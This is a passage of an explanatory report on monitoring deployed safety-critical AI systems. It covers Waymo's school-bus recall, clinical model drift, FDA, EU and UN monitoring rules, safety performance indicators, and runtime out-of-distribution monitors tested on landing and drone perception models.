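# Monitoring deployed AI systems in safety-critical settings, resolving their faults and shutting them down safely

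## Why AI systems need watching after release

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system in real use so that people can find its faults, limit the harm, and repair or stop the system. In September 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a unit of Alphabet, began driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo traced the fault to its August software update in a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, titled *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo repaired the software that November, but NHTSA opened a new inquiry a year later because most of the violations had come after the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

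Waymo's driving software is a *learned system*, meaning its behaviour comes at least partly from a model that engineers fitted to data. Programs that mark suspicious areas on chest scans or warn nurses of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are also learned systems. A use is *safety-critical* when a failure in it can injure or kill someone. The *provider* develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer* uses it in its own work. A hospital that buys a sepsis model is a deployer. Waymo is both provider and deployer. Its repair was simpler than most because it owned every affected vehicle and could update them all itself. It still had to carry out a *recall*, a formal action to correct or remove a product with a safety defect. This recall consisted only of a software update to 3,067 vehicles.

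Permission to release a system depends on a *safety case*, a documented, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Under draft United Nations rules on automated driving, as the law firm Sidley describes them, the manufacturer uses the safety case to show that it has identified and mitigated the hazards and validated the system for its intended scope. That scope is defined by the *operating limits*, the conditions in which the system is approved to work. In transport, these limits are called the operational design domain.

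*Drift* is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes, that can make the model less accurate. A *confirmed outcome*, also called ground truth or a label, is the truth established after a prediction, such as the biopsy result that follows a scan. Nobody can score a prediction without one. An *incident* is an event that caused harm or broke a safety rule, and a *near miss* is one that could have caused harm but did not. A taxi that passes a loading school bus has broken a safety rule, so the event is an incident even if no collision follows.

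### What testing before release cannot settle

A provider can test an AI system only against cases that somebody has thought to write down. Engineers use learned models for tasks such as driving and reading scans because nobody can write out the full rules for them, and the list of test cases is incomplete in the same way. Waymo's vehicles were designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles, but they also had to stay still for a school bus with its stop arm out. When the software judged that the car was in the school bus's way, it put the first requirement ahead of the second and moved the car. The fix reversed that order. A recall notice from NHTSA (2026) described another gap, in which the software might let a car on a faster road slow down and then drive into standing water.

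Tests in controlled settings also leave out much of the variety of real use, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input, so a system that passes a test once may fail it the next time.

Other failures give no sign. A sepsis model that has become worse keeps producing scores that look just like the good ones, whereas a jammed pump stops. The school-bus fault was easy to see by comparison. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that Austin's school district documented 19 violations, and that the bus in one of them had cameras that film any vehicle passing its extended stop arm.

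Confirmed outcomes for clinical prediction models are often late, costly or missing, according to the position paper *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025). Clinicians tend to check performance manually and only occasionally, and patients may be seriously harmed before anyone notices a decline. Overall accuracy can also hide a decline in a small group of patients. If a model is right for 90% of patients and its accuracy then falls to 60% in a group that makes up 5% of them, overall accuracy drops only to 88.5%.

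Formal reports of harm are a poor record of how AI systems fail after release. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, a study of the US adverse-event database covering AI devices authorised from 2010 through 2023, found much of the information missing, vague or misleading. The risks most particular to AI, such as unrepresentative training data, did not appear in the reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices cleared in the US up to July 2023 had adverse-event reports and 5.8% had recalls, lower rates than for devices without AI that took the same regulatory route. Because reporting is so poor, these rates may mean that the AI devices are safer or only that their failures are recorded less often.

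Conditions can also change after a system is released. When a hospital buys new equipment, takes in a different mix of patients or adopts a new treatment guideline, the associations that a model learned from old records can weaken or no longer hold. Dolin and colleagues list all three changes among the causes of declining performance in clinical models. Statistical tests can measure such drift, though some need confirmed outcomes, which are scarce.

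The provider also changes the system. Waymo's features for giving way to priority vehicles predated the school-bus fault, but its August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes wrongly concluded that the car was in a bus's way. The change in one component had exposed a weakness in how another used its results. For safety purposes, every update is therefore a new release, and evidence gathered on the old version only partly applies to it. Deployers who depend on vendors have less control over these changes, and some who took part in NIST's research said it was difficult to keep up with rapid vendor releases.

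Conventional software has some of these problems too. Rao and colleagues note that by 2008 software developers were already converging on routine quality checks throughout a product's life, including while it is in use. They judge that the resulting tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems require.

### Ten tasks on three time scales

Work after release consists of ten tasks. The dates of the school-bus case show what each task involves. Most of these dates come from the chronology that Waymo filed with NHTSA.

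| Task | What it involves | In the school-bus case |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decide what to measure, which values call for action and who acts | Waymo had field monitoring, a Field Safety Committee and a Safety Board |
| Watch | Collect data and reports from use | 22 September 2025: field monitoring picked up a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then drove on |
| Detect | Recognise that something is wrong | October: staff analysed a rise in the rate of such events |
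| Rank | Judge how serious and urgent it is | 30 October: the committee decided not to wait for the next regular release |
| Contain | Limit harm before the cause is known or repaired | The chronology lists no interim restriction |
| Investigate | Find the cause | October: engineers identified the behaviour behind the events |
| Repair | Correct the fault | 5–17 November: new software went to all affected vehicles |
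| Check | Confirm that the repair works and has broken nothing else | Waymo validated the update before sending it out; NHTSA began to review the remedy in November 2026 |
| Stop or withdraw | Halt the system for a time, or remove it for good | The chronology lists no suspension of service |
| Notify | Tell authorities, users and the public | 10 December: Waymo filed its recall report |

In practice, operators skip steps and return to earlier ones. They often have to contain a fault before anyone understands it, as Waymo did twice in 2026. To address the risk from flooded roads, it tightened the weather limits on its operations and updated its maps. These changes reached every affected vehicle by 20 April, while engineers were still developing the final remedy. After its cars made errors around construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could find the root causes, and decided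 on a recall on 8 June, according to its filing with NHTSA (2026).

NHTSA is still investigating whether Waymo's school-bus remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. St-Pierre (2026) reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* that Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026. The November update may have fallen short and later changes succeeded, but violations could also have continued without citations, since a citation requires someone to see the violation and act on it.

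Some of these tasks take place within seconds, inside a single device. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, on the morning of 12 January 2026 a Waymo taxi in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading students. The car sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. Nobody watching the fleet as a whole could have stepped in. The November update had changed how the software prioritizes its objectives, which is little help when a person supplies the wrong fact. A monitoring plan that covers only the software would miss the assistant's error.

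The same tasks take weeks across a fleet or a hospital. A rising rate of cars slowing and then driving on, measured across about three thousand vehicles, is evidence of a fault, since a single case could be an oddity. Waymo took eight weeks from the first known event to update its last vehicle, and it knew of 12 related citations from that period. A hospital may need longer because it has to wait for confirmed outcomes.

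Other work continues for as long as the system is in use. Drift and updates accumulate over the years, and eventually somebody has to decide whether to keep the system in service. Regulators have begun to write this long-term work into law. A UN regulation of June 2026 requires makers of automated vehicles to monitor performance continuously after deployment, according to UN News (2026). A companion proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), aims for safety over the vehicle's whole life.

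### How mature the practice is

The NIST report is the broadest recent study of what people who monitor AI systems know and what they lack. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 experts from universities, civil society and industry, and one with 157 participants. (These add up to 216, although the report gives a total of more than 250.) The center's staff also reviewed 87 papers and sorted what they had read and heard by theme.

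Rao and colleagues identified six categories of monitoring. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its infrastructure delivers a steady service. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact. The other three categories are security (attacks and misuse), compliance (laws, standards and guidelines) and large-scale impacts (wide effects on human flourishing).

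The report does not rank the categories by danger. In safety-critical uses, functionality and human factors are most directly linked to injury. The September 2025 fault falls under functionality, and the wrong answer from Michigan falls under human factors. Operational monitoring matters as much where safety depends on the service being available, such as when a car has stopped to request remote help. Security becomes a safety matter when an attacker can deliberately cause the same failures. Compliance checks and society-wide measures will seldom warn in time to prevent a particular injury. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected this category.

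Their main finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terms are still "nascent". Participants lacked agreed baselines and thresholds, reliable ways to detect drift, and good sets of confirmed outcomes. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", a problem that better measurement alone would not solve.

This evidence shows what practitioners think, based on notes of unrecorded meetings, and the report is mainly about generative AI. Makers of cars and medical devices work within established systems for defects and recalls. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that useful methods may exist in research outside AI and be overlooked. The judgment of immaturity is probably truer of measuring learned models than of handling incidents after someone notices them.

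Dolin and colleagues state that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a post-deployment surveillance plan. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, October 2024) is the source of the figure. The reviewers read the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. For 62 of the devices (9.0%), they found a prospective study for post-market surveillance, which follows a device over time once it is on sale.

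The 9% figure is a good measure of disclosure but a weak measure of how many devices are monitored. Some manufacturers may have monitoring plans that don't include a study, or may monitor their products without mentioning it in the public summary, which omits parts of the full file. Others may never have carried out the study they described. Disclosure was poor in other respects too, with fewer than half of the summaries giving detailed results of performance studies.

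The count also ends before the FDA's 2025 draft guidance, which advises manufacturers to have a plan for monitoring performance after sale, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. The number of authorised AI devices has since reached 1,357, nearly twice as many as the reviewers examined, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 16.7% of 168 devices authorised in 2024 reported a predetermined change control plan, which sets out in advance how the maker may modify the model. Such a plan covers updates rather than monitoring, so the difference between 9% and 16.7% does not show that monitoring has improved.

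## Deciding what to measure and when to act

A safety case depends on assumptions about the system and the conditions it will meet, and some of them will turn out to be wrong. A *safety indicator* is a measured quantity with a threshold, chosen so that crossing the threshold casts doubt on the safety case. Engineers should choose indicators and decide how staff will respond to a crossed threshold before release, because once a fault has appeared, people can nearly always find a reason to wait for more data.

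UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, requires such indicators, which it calls *safety performance indicators*. The current edition dates from March 2023, according to GlobalSpec's *UL Standard for Safety Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). The standard prescribes the topics a safety case must address but contains no pass/fail criteria for safety, as UL's *Intent and key principles* explains. A company that follows the standard has to set its own thresholds and defend them.

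### From an assumption to an action

Under UL 4600, an indicator is a measured value compared with a threshold to test a claim in the safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) gives the example of a camera that misses 1% of objects. That figure is not yet an indicator, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the car's other sensors and where it drives. Smooth cornering is worth measuring for passengers' comfort, but it is a safety indicator only if a safety claim depends on it. When a value crosses its threshold, the claim is false and the safety case needs revising.

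A claim can still be false while its indicator stays within the threshold, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. A large safety case also contains more claims than anyone can measure, so some have no indicator. A month without alarms is therefore fairly weak evidence that a system is safe.

*Lagging* indicators count harm or rule-breaking that has already happened, such as collisions per million miles. *Leading* indicators count events that tend to come before harm, such as one sensor failing to detect a pedestrian or a fail-safe activating unexpectedly. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) gives another example, the number of objects the software classifies with low confidence. Lagging indicators alone do not satisfy UL 4600. TRL's *In use monitoring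 of AVs*, a British study of how a regulator could track automated vehicles, also concludes that traffic safety statistics are insufficient without leading indicators.

An indicator is of little use until someone has also settled these points:

- **Data source:** where the measurements come from, and preferably a separate source to check them against.
- **Exposure:** the number of chances the event had to occur, counted in miles, patients or flights.
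- **Owner:** a named person with the authority to act.
- **Action:** what the owner must do, and how soon.

The action is the part that organisations most easily leave out, and one participant in NIST's workshops complained of this gap. For vehicles, Ratiu and colleagues describe responses ranging from lowering the speed, to barring cars from certain areas, to grounding the fleet. The time available to respond depends on how far the risk has risen and on the size of the fleet, since a large fleet meets the same hazard more often.

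### Two worked examples

The table below takes one assumption about a driverless taxi and one about a tool that marks suspected cancers on chest scans. The numbers are illustrative, and a real provider would have to justify its own.

| | Driverless taxi | Chest-scan tool |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The car stays stopped while a school bus has its stop arm out | The tool marks at least 90% of the cancers on this hospital's scans |
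| Leading indicator | Cars that start to move, then stop again, while the arm is out | Share of scans on which the tool marks something |
| Lagging indicator | Cars that pass the bus | Cancers that the tool missed |
| Data source | Car logs and video; school districts' bus cameras | The tool's log; biopsy results and later diagnoses |
| Exposure | Encounters with loading school buses | Scans (leading); confirmed cancers (lagging) |
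| Threshold | Leading: more than 1 in 1,000 encounters. Lagging: one confirmed pass | Leading: below 6.2% or above 9.8% in a week. Lagging: 33 misses in the last 200 cancers |
| Owner | The provider's head of fleet safety | The hospital's head of radiology, with a named contact at the provider |
| Action | Within 24 hours, keep cars away from school-bus stops at loading times until engineers find the cause | The same day, stop relying on the tool's marks and look for changes in scanners, patients or software |

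For the taxi, the choice of exposure measure matters most. Cars drive most of their miles nowhere near a loading school bus, and they meet very few during the summer holidays, so a rate per mile would look excellent in July however badly the software handled school buses. A rate per encounter removes this distortion, but the provider has to find the encounters in its logs, and a car that failed to recognise a bus may not have logged one. The school district's cameras are valuable because they do not depend on the car's perception.

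The assumption can also be divided into smaller ones: that the car recognises the bus and its signals, that the software prioritises stopping over making way, and that a remote assistant answers any question correctly. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes a similar method, in which engineers trace a hazard back to its possible causes and derive monitors from them. Here it would yield an indicator for the assistants, such as the share of their answers that a second reviewer, watching the same video, judges to be wrong. The wrong answer from Michigan would have counted towards that share.

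A single confirmed pass crosses the lagging threshold because the safety case allows none. If Waymo had written down a rule like the one in the table, someone would have had to either restrict service in September 2025, after the first known event, or explain why not.

This indicator is easy to design now that everyone knows about the fault. A broader measure, such as traffic violations of every type per million miles, would have been more likely to catch a fault nobody had imagined. Providers need both broad and narrow indicators, since a broad rate can hide a small but dangerous problem and a narrow one covers only what its designers thought of.

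Suppose the hospital's tool marked something on 8% of scans during validation and now processes 2,000 scans a week. It should then mark about 160 scans a week. Chance alone makes the weekly number vary with a standard deviation of about 12, so limits three standard deviations either side of 160 fall at 124 and 196, or 6.2% and 9.8% of scans. If nothing had changed, the weekly number would cross one of these limits about once in seven years.

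A crossing shows that something has changed, but the change may be harmless. For example, the hospital may have bought a scanner with sharper images or begun to see more smokers. So the first action is to take a precaution and check the tool, not to remove it. According to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the FDA similarly says in its draft guidance on AI devices that factors that may alter performance do not always raise concerns about harm to patients, but that manufacturers should consider their effect.

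The number of missed cancers is closer to what matters, but it takes much longer to collect. If 1% of scans show a cancer, the hospital needs ten weeks to accumulate 200 cancers, and then perhaps months for the diagnoses to arrive. At the promised accuracy, the tool would miss about 20 of these, and chance alone would rarely raise that number to 33. The count is probably also too low, because a cancer that both the tool and the radiologist miss may be found years later or at another hospital. Statistical tests for falling accuracy can make better use of the same data, but they cannot shorten the wait for a diagnosis.

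These limits also depend on the number of scans. At a hospital with 100 scans a week, the expected number of marked scans is eight and the lower limit is below zero, so the tool could stop marking scans entirely without crossing it. A small hospital has to pool several months of data or combine its data with those of other hospitals.

### How much a clean record proves

When an event has not occurred in n independent exposures, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper bound on its true rate at about 3/n. At a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no events would be less than 5%.

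Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that pace, ruling out a rate above one event per million miles would take three million miles without an event, or a week and a half. Ruling out a rate above one per 100 million miles would take 300 million miles without an event, or 150 weeks. If one event occurred in that time, the fleet would need about 474 million miles in total, or some 237 weeks.

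The calculation assumes that every event is detected and that the rate stays constant, but software updates can change the rate. A fleet that received a major update every six weeks would cover 12 million miles on each version, enough to rule out only rates above one event per four million miles. Engineers have to judge how much of the earlier record still counts, based on what the update changed. Ratiu and colleagues note that UL 4600 requires companies to record which component version each measurement came from and to consider whether an update calls for new indicators.

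Exposure can also show that a problem is probably larger than the reports suggest. When NHTSA opened its inquiry into the school-bus fault, it had one media report and no record of a crash or injury. It still judged that similar earlier incidents were likely, partly because the fleet had driven so many miles.

Harm counts remain hard to interpret even after some harm has occurred. Koopman and Kane describe a safety case that allows one incident of a given type per 100 million kilometres. One such incident does not prove that the safety case is wrong, so analysts have to look at the whole fleet's history. If the alarm threshold were two incidents, a system with exactly the permitted rate would still reach it in about 26% of 100-million-kilometre periods. Raising the threshold to four cuts these false alarms to about 2%, but a system with three times the permitted rate would then reach it only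 35% of the time. A bigger fleet would cover the distance sooner, but just as many people would be hurt over that distance.

Rare harms therefore need leading indicators. If cars brake hard to avoid a collision once every 10,000 miles, a fleet driving two million miles a week produces 200 such events, and a rise to 300 would be obvious within the week. This adds the assumption that hard braking and collisions rise and fall together, but a software update could make cars brake earlier and more often while making them safer. UL 4600 highly recommends that companies compare the risk predicted by their leading indicators with the harm that later occurred, and recalibrate.

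Ratiu and colleagues propose applying the same idea to the whole set of indicators. If a serious loss occurs and no lower-level indicator has crossed its threshold, the set has a gap. If new alarms arrive before staff have finished analysing earlier ones from the same indicator, the safety team is overloaded. If an indicator crosses its threshold again after the response to it, the response did not work. The school-bus violations that followed Waymo's November 2025 repair would have triggered that last check. The researchers, from Volkswagen companies and two German universities, had not yet tried the checks on a real fleet, but the checks take little effort to adopt.

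### Who must have a monitoring plan

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of any high-risk AI system to monitor it. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risk, and follow a written monitoring plan that forms part of the technical documentation. An amendment of July 2026 gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance with a template for the plan, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. The article does not require the plan to set thresholds, name owners or prescribe actions, so whether plans include these depends heavily on the template.

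The duty has not started yet. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products under EU safety law. Monitoring under Article 72 checks compliance with those rules, so in practice it begins on the same dates. Providers of stand-alone systems may have only three months between the template's release and the start of the duty. Where product law already requires a monitoring plan, providers can add the AI elements to it instead of writing a second one.

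American device makers face a weaker expectation. The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, which it published as a draft in January 2025, was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency put its completion among its top priorities for the coming year. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported the decision. Whether manufacturers must submit the monitoring plan that the draft advises depends on their route to market:

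- **510(k)**, for devices substantially equivalent to one already on sale: the FDA generally requires no plan unless monitoring is a set condition for that type of device.
- **De Novo**, for new types of device without an equivalent: a plan may be necessary to control the risks.
- **Premarket approval**, for the highest-risk devices: a plan may be a condition of approval.

More than 96% of AI devices on the US market take the 510(k) route, according to figures from the American Hospital Association (AHA) in 24x7, a magazine for people who manage medical equipment. A monitoring plan is therefore usually optional when these devices are cleared. Manufacturers must still monitor their devices and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA.

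The UN rules for automated driving rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Manufacturers will have to report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) argues that the monitoring should give an early sign when a car responds differently from the system that passed its approval assessment.

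The UN's vehicle forum voted for two versions of these rules in June 2026. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a page by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, compares them. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries have to write into their own law. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, under which countries recognise each other's approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will be adopted and take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The earliest date is therefore the end of January 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the accompanying guidance was still under revision in September, and one proposal would add sources on safety performance indicators.

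The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require manufacturers to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks throughout its lifetime, and to run a safety management system.

### Whether existing device rules are enough

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked which metrics and data sources people use to measure the performance of AI devices in clinical use, what triggers a closer evaluation, and how people respond when performance declines. It proposed no policy, but many replies dealt with whether AI needs its own monitoring rules.

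Device makers said that AI does not need its own monitoring framework. US law already requires them to run a *quality management system*, a set of written procedures for designing devices, handling complaints and correcting faults. The trade association AdvaMed urged the FDA to use these systems rather than build new frameworks "uniquely for AI", according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association listed duties that apply to every device, including measuring feedback, handling complaints and controlling products that do not meet requirements. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, said that manufacturers already assess device logs and complaints. Under a second framework, they would have to document much of the same work twice.

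Complaints are a poor way to find a gradual decline, though, because a radiologist is unlikely to notice that a tool now misses 15% of cancers where it used to miss 10%. The general duty to measure feedback is broad enough to include a check for drift, but a company could satisfy it without one. The industry's argument also relies on risk management and complaint handling, but RAPS reports that problems with these procedures are among those FDA inspectors note most often under the new quality regulation. That finding covers all devices, so it does not show how common these problems are among AI makers.

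The AHA, which represents hospitals, wants the FDA to change its adverse event reports. The current form has categories for malfunction, injury and death, but no place to record that a model has drifted or that patients differ from those in its training data. The finding that the risks most specific to AI are missing from the FDA's database supports this complaint.

AMIA, an association of 5,500 health information specialists, calls for continuous monitoring for drift as standard practice in its reply, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World* (2025). It also calls for separate results for different groups of patients and set triggers for revalidating or correcting a device.

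The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The AHA also warned against an entirely new regulatory structure, and asked the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices. The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient advocates and care providers, favoured existing tools but accepted mandatory studies after sale for high-risk devices. A monitoring plan fits easily within a quality management system, so the makers have the better argument about legal form. But the researchers are more convincing on substance, because existing rules do not specify what to measure, how often, or what value should trigger action.

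The FDA has not settled the matter. In August 2026 it again asked about monitoring after sale, in a discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, 2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Money is a large part of the disagreement. Monitoring takes staff and computing, and the AHA says that small, rural and safety-net hospitals (those that treat many patients who cannot pay) may have too little of either. It wants federal agencies to consider training, technical help and possibly funding. AdvaMed wants to avoid "unnecessary regulatory burden". If manufacturers have to do the monitoring, they will probably raise prices to cover some of the cost. If the job is left to hospitals, those with the fewest staff are likely to monitor least, and their patients may also differ most from the ones in the training data.

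The data are split between the same parties. A manufacturer can have the tool's logs from every customer, but the biopsy results and later diagnoses are in each hospital's records, so neither the manufacturer nor a single hospital can calculate a miss rate across many hospitals on its own. Waymo avoided this problem because it both built and operated its cars. AMIA proposes that institutions share data and publish combined results, which would also help hospitals too small to detect a change by themselves. This would require common data standards, protection for patients' privacy and somebody to run the system. The same gap exists in Europe, where deployers "may" provide the data under Article 72, so a provider that needs confirmed outcomes would be wise to require them in the sales contract.

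## Detecting failures while the system is running

Most indicators in a monitoring plan need days or months of data, but a driverless car or a landing aircraft needs a warning within about a second, long before anyone can establish whether the model was right. A *runtime monitor* checks inputs, internal signals or outputs while the system runs and can trigger a response. Because it has no confirmed outcomes to compare with, it looks for signs that tend to accompany errors, such as an unusual image or two sensors that disagree. Each sign is absent for some errors and sometimes appears when the model is right.

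### What a monitor can check

| Check | Example | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | The aircraft is between 20 and 50 metres up | Errors in permitted conditions; conditions that no sensor measures |
| Resemblance to training data | The image is about as bright as the training images | Errors on ordinary-looking inputs |
| The model's uncertainty | Confidence in the best answer is above a threshold | Confident errors; objects the model never noticed |
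| Plausibility of outputs | A detected pedestrian does not vanish between two images | Errors that are steady and physically possible |
| Agreement between sensors | Camera and radar both report an obstacle | Errors that affect both sensors |

Operating-limit checks are mostly simple rules about measured quantities, so engineers can verify them much as they verify conventional software. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one for a model that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Their limits describe a cone of permitted approaches, with ranges for the aircraft's distance, path and tilt. Only 64% of their training images fell inside that cone, so they had to discard the rest to make the model's training match its stated limits. They also made test images with added fog, blur and noise. These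 changes did not affect the aircraft's recorded position, so the limit check could not detect them.

Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes between monitoring a model's inputs, its outputs and its internal representation of the situation, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). A model can give a confident answer about a normal-looking image even when the features it normally relies on are absent from its internal signals. The paper proposes discarding such answers.

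Confidence scores are a weak guide to missed objects. A detector gives a score to each object it proposes, so if it misses a pedestrian completely, there may be no score to check, as *TRIM* (2026) points out.

A second sensor helps only if it can make the same distinctions as the first. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Sena Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down for a moving vehicle. A simple laser sensor detects both but cannot tell them apart, and a car that stopped for every object would be of little use.

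Most of these checks would probably have missed Waymo's school-bus fault of 2025. The streets were within the operating limits, school buses are common, and driving slowly past a stationary vehicle is physically plausible. A rule against moving while a stop arm is out could have caught the fault if the car recognised the arm.

### A flight test above a landing pad

An air taxi must not land while someone is standing on the pad. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested monitors for this task at the German Aerospace Center. They fitted a six-rotor drone with a camera and a neural network that detects people. The network's operating limits required the drone to fly over a fenced-off area of the airfield, at an altitude of 20 to 50 metres and a speed of up to 10 metres per second, with the camera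 within 10 degrees of vertical. The software treated a detection as trustworthy only if the drone was inside these limits and the image resembled the training data.

The team made 12 flights in October 2022, using mannequins so that nobody had to stand under the drone. On several flights they deliberately flew too high, too low or too fast, or tilted the camera. They recorded 6,993 images, picked 587 at random and labelled them by hand. *Precision* is the share of reported detections that are real, and *recall* is the share of real objects that the network detects.

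| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Inside the operating limits | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The network worked well inside the limits but not outside them. These pilots flew outside the limits on purpose, and how much the check would help in ordinary service depends on how often aircraft stray outside them. Even inside the limits, the network missed 13% of the mannequins, and the check gives no warning of such misses.

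For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera vertical, so its altitude, speed and camera angle were all permitted. The blur was detectable from the share of pixels lying on an edge, which never exceeded 0.01 with the tape on and never fell below 0.1 in the comparison images. Brightness, saturation and entropy (a measure of an image's complexity) hardly changed, so a monitor that used only those three would have missed the fault. The team had not connected the monitors to the autopilot, so the flights do not show whether a warning would come in time to stop a landing.

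### Scoring one input at a time

Separate limits on each property can miss an odd combination of values. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input lies from the training data while allowing for the way its features vary together. Torens and colleagues applied it to their four image properties, and other monitors apply it to values inside a neural network. The procedure is:

1. Run the training images through the network and record a list of internal values, the feature vector f, for each image.
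2. Calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these vectors.
3. For each new input, calculate D = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).
4. Raise an alarm if D exceeds a cutoff, such as the value that 99% of normal inputs stay below.

Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. An input two units above average on both has a distance of 2.1. An input two units above average on one and two below on the other has a distance of 8.9, because normal inputs almost never show that combination. A lower cutoff removes more bad inputs but leaves the system without its model more often.

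The model's last layer gives each class k a raw score zₖ. The *softmax* function turns these into confidence scores, which are positive and add up to one: pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The simplest confidence monitor raises an alarm when the largest pₖ is below a threshold. An *energy* monitor uses only the denominator, E = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and raises an alarm when E is high, because familiar inputs tend to have low energy.

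Softmax confidence and energy can disagree because softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores, whereas energy also reflects their overall size, which may be lower for an unfamiliar input. With three classes, for example, raw scores of 12, 2 and 2 give a confidence of 99.99%, and so do raw scores of 4, −6 and −6, but the energy is −12 for the first set and −4 for the second.

More elaborate scores are not reliably better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, describes a comparison of several such scores on image data. No score was best across all datasets and models, but the plain softmax threshold did best overall.

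A monitor may catch little once it has to keep false alarms low. *TERMon* (2026), a benchmark, tested a compact monitor for small devices on a model that classifies everyday photographs. When set to flag 1% of normal images, the monitor flagged only 4.9% of pictures of house numbers, which the model had no category for. Increasing the number of monitored features from 8 to 232 raised this to 5.4%. Some ordinary photographs are hard for the model and produce the same signs of uncertainty as the house numbers, so no threshold separates the two groups well.

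Detection also depended on the type of damage. The monitor flagged 76.2% of images with severely altered contrast but missed most images with noise, blur or compression. Larger monitors may do better. Hodge and colleagues mention a model, trained on images and text, that detected unfamiliar images with over 90% accuracy, even when they were similar to the training data. However, it had to be given the names of the unfamiliar classes, which developers can't provide for hazards they haven't anticipated.

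### Comparing a window of inputs

A group of recent inputs can be unusual even if each one looks normal. *SafeML*, by Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, compares the cumulative distribution of recent inputs with that of the training data. For a feature such as brightness, the cumulative distribution F(x) is the share of values no greater than x.

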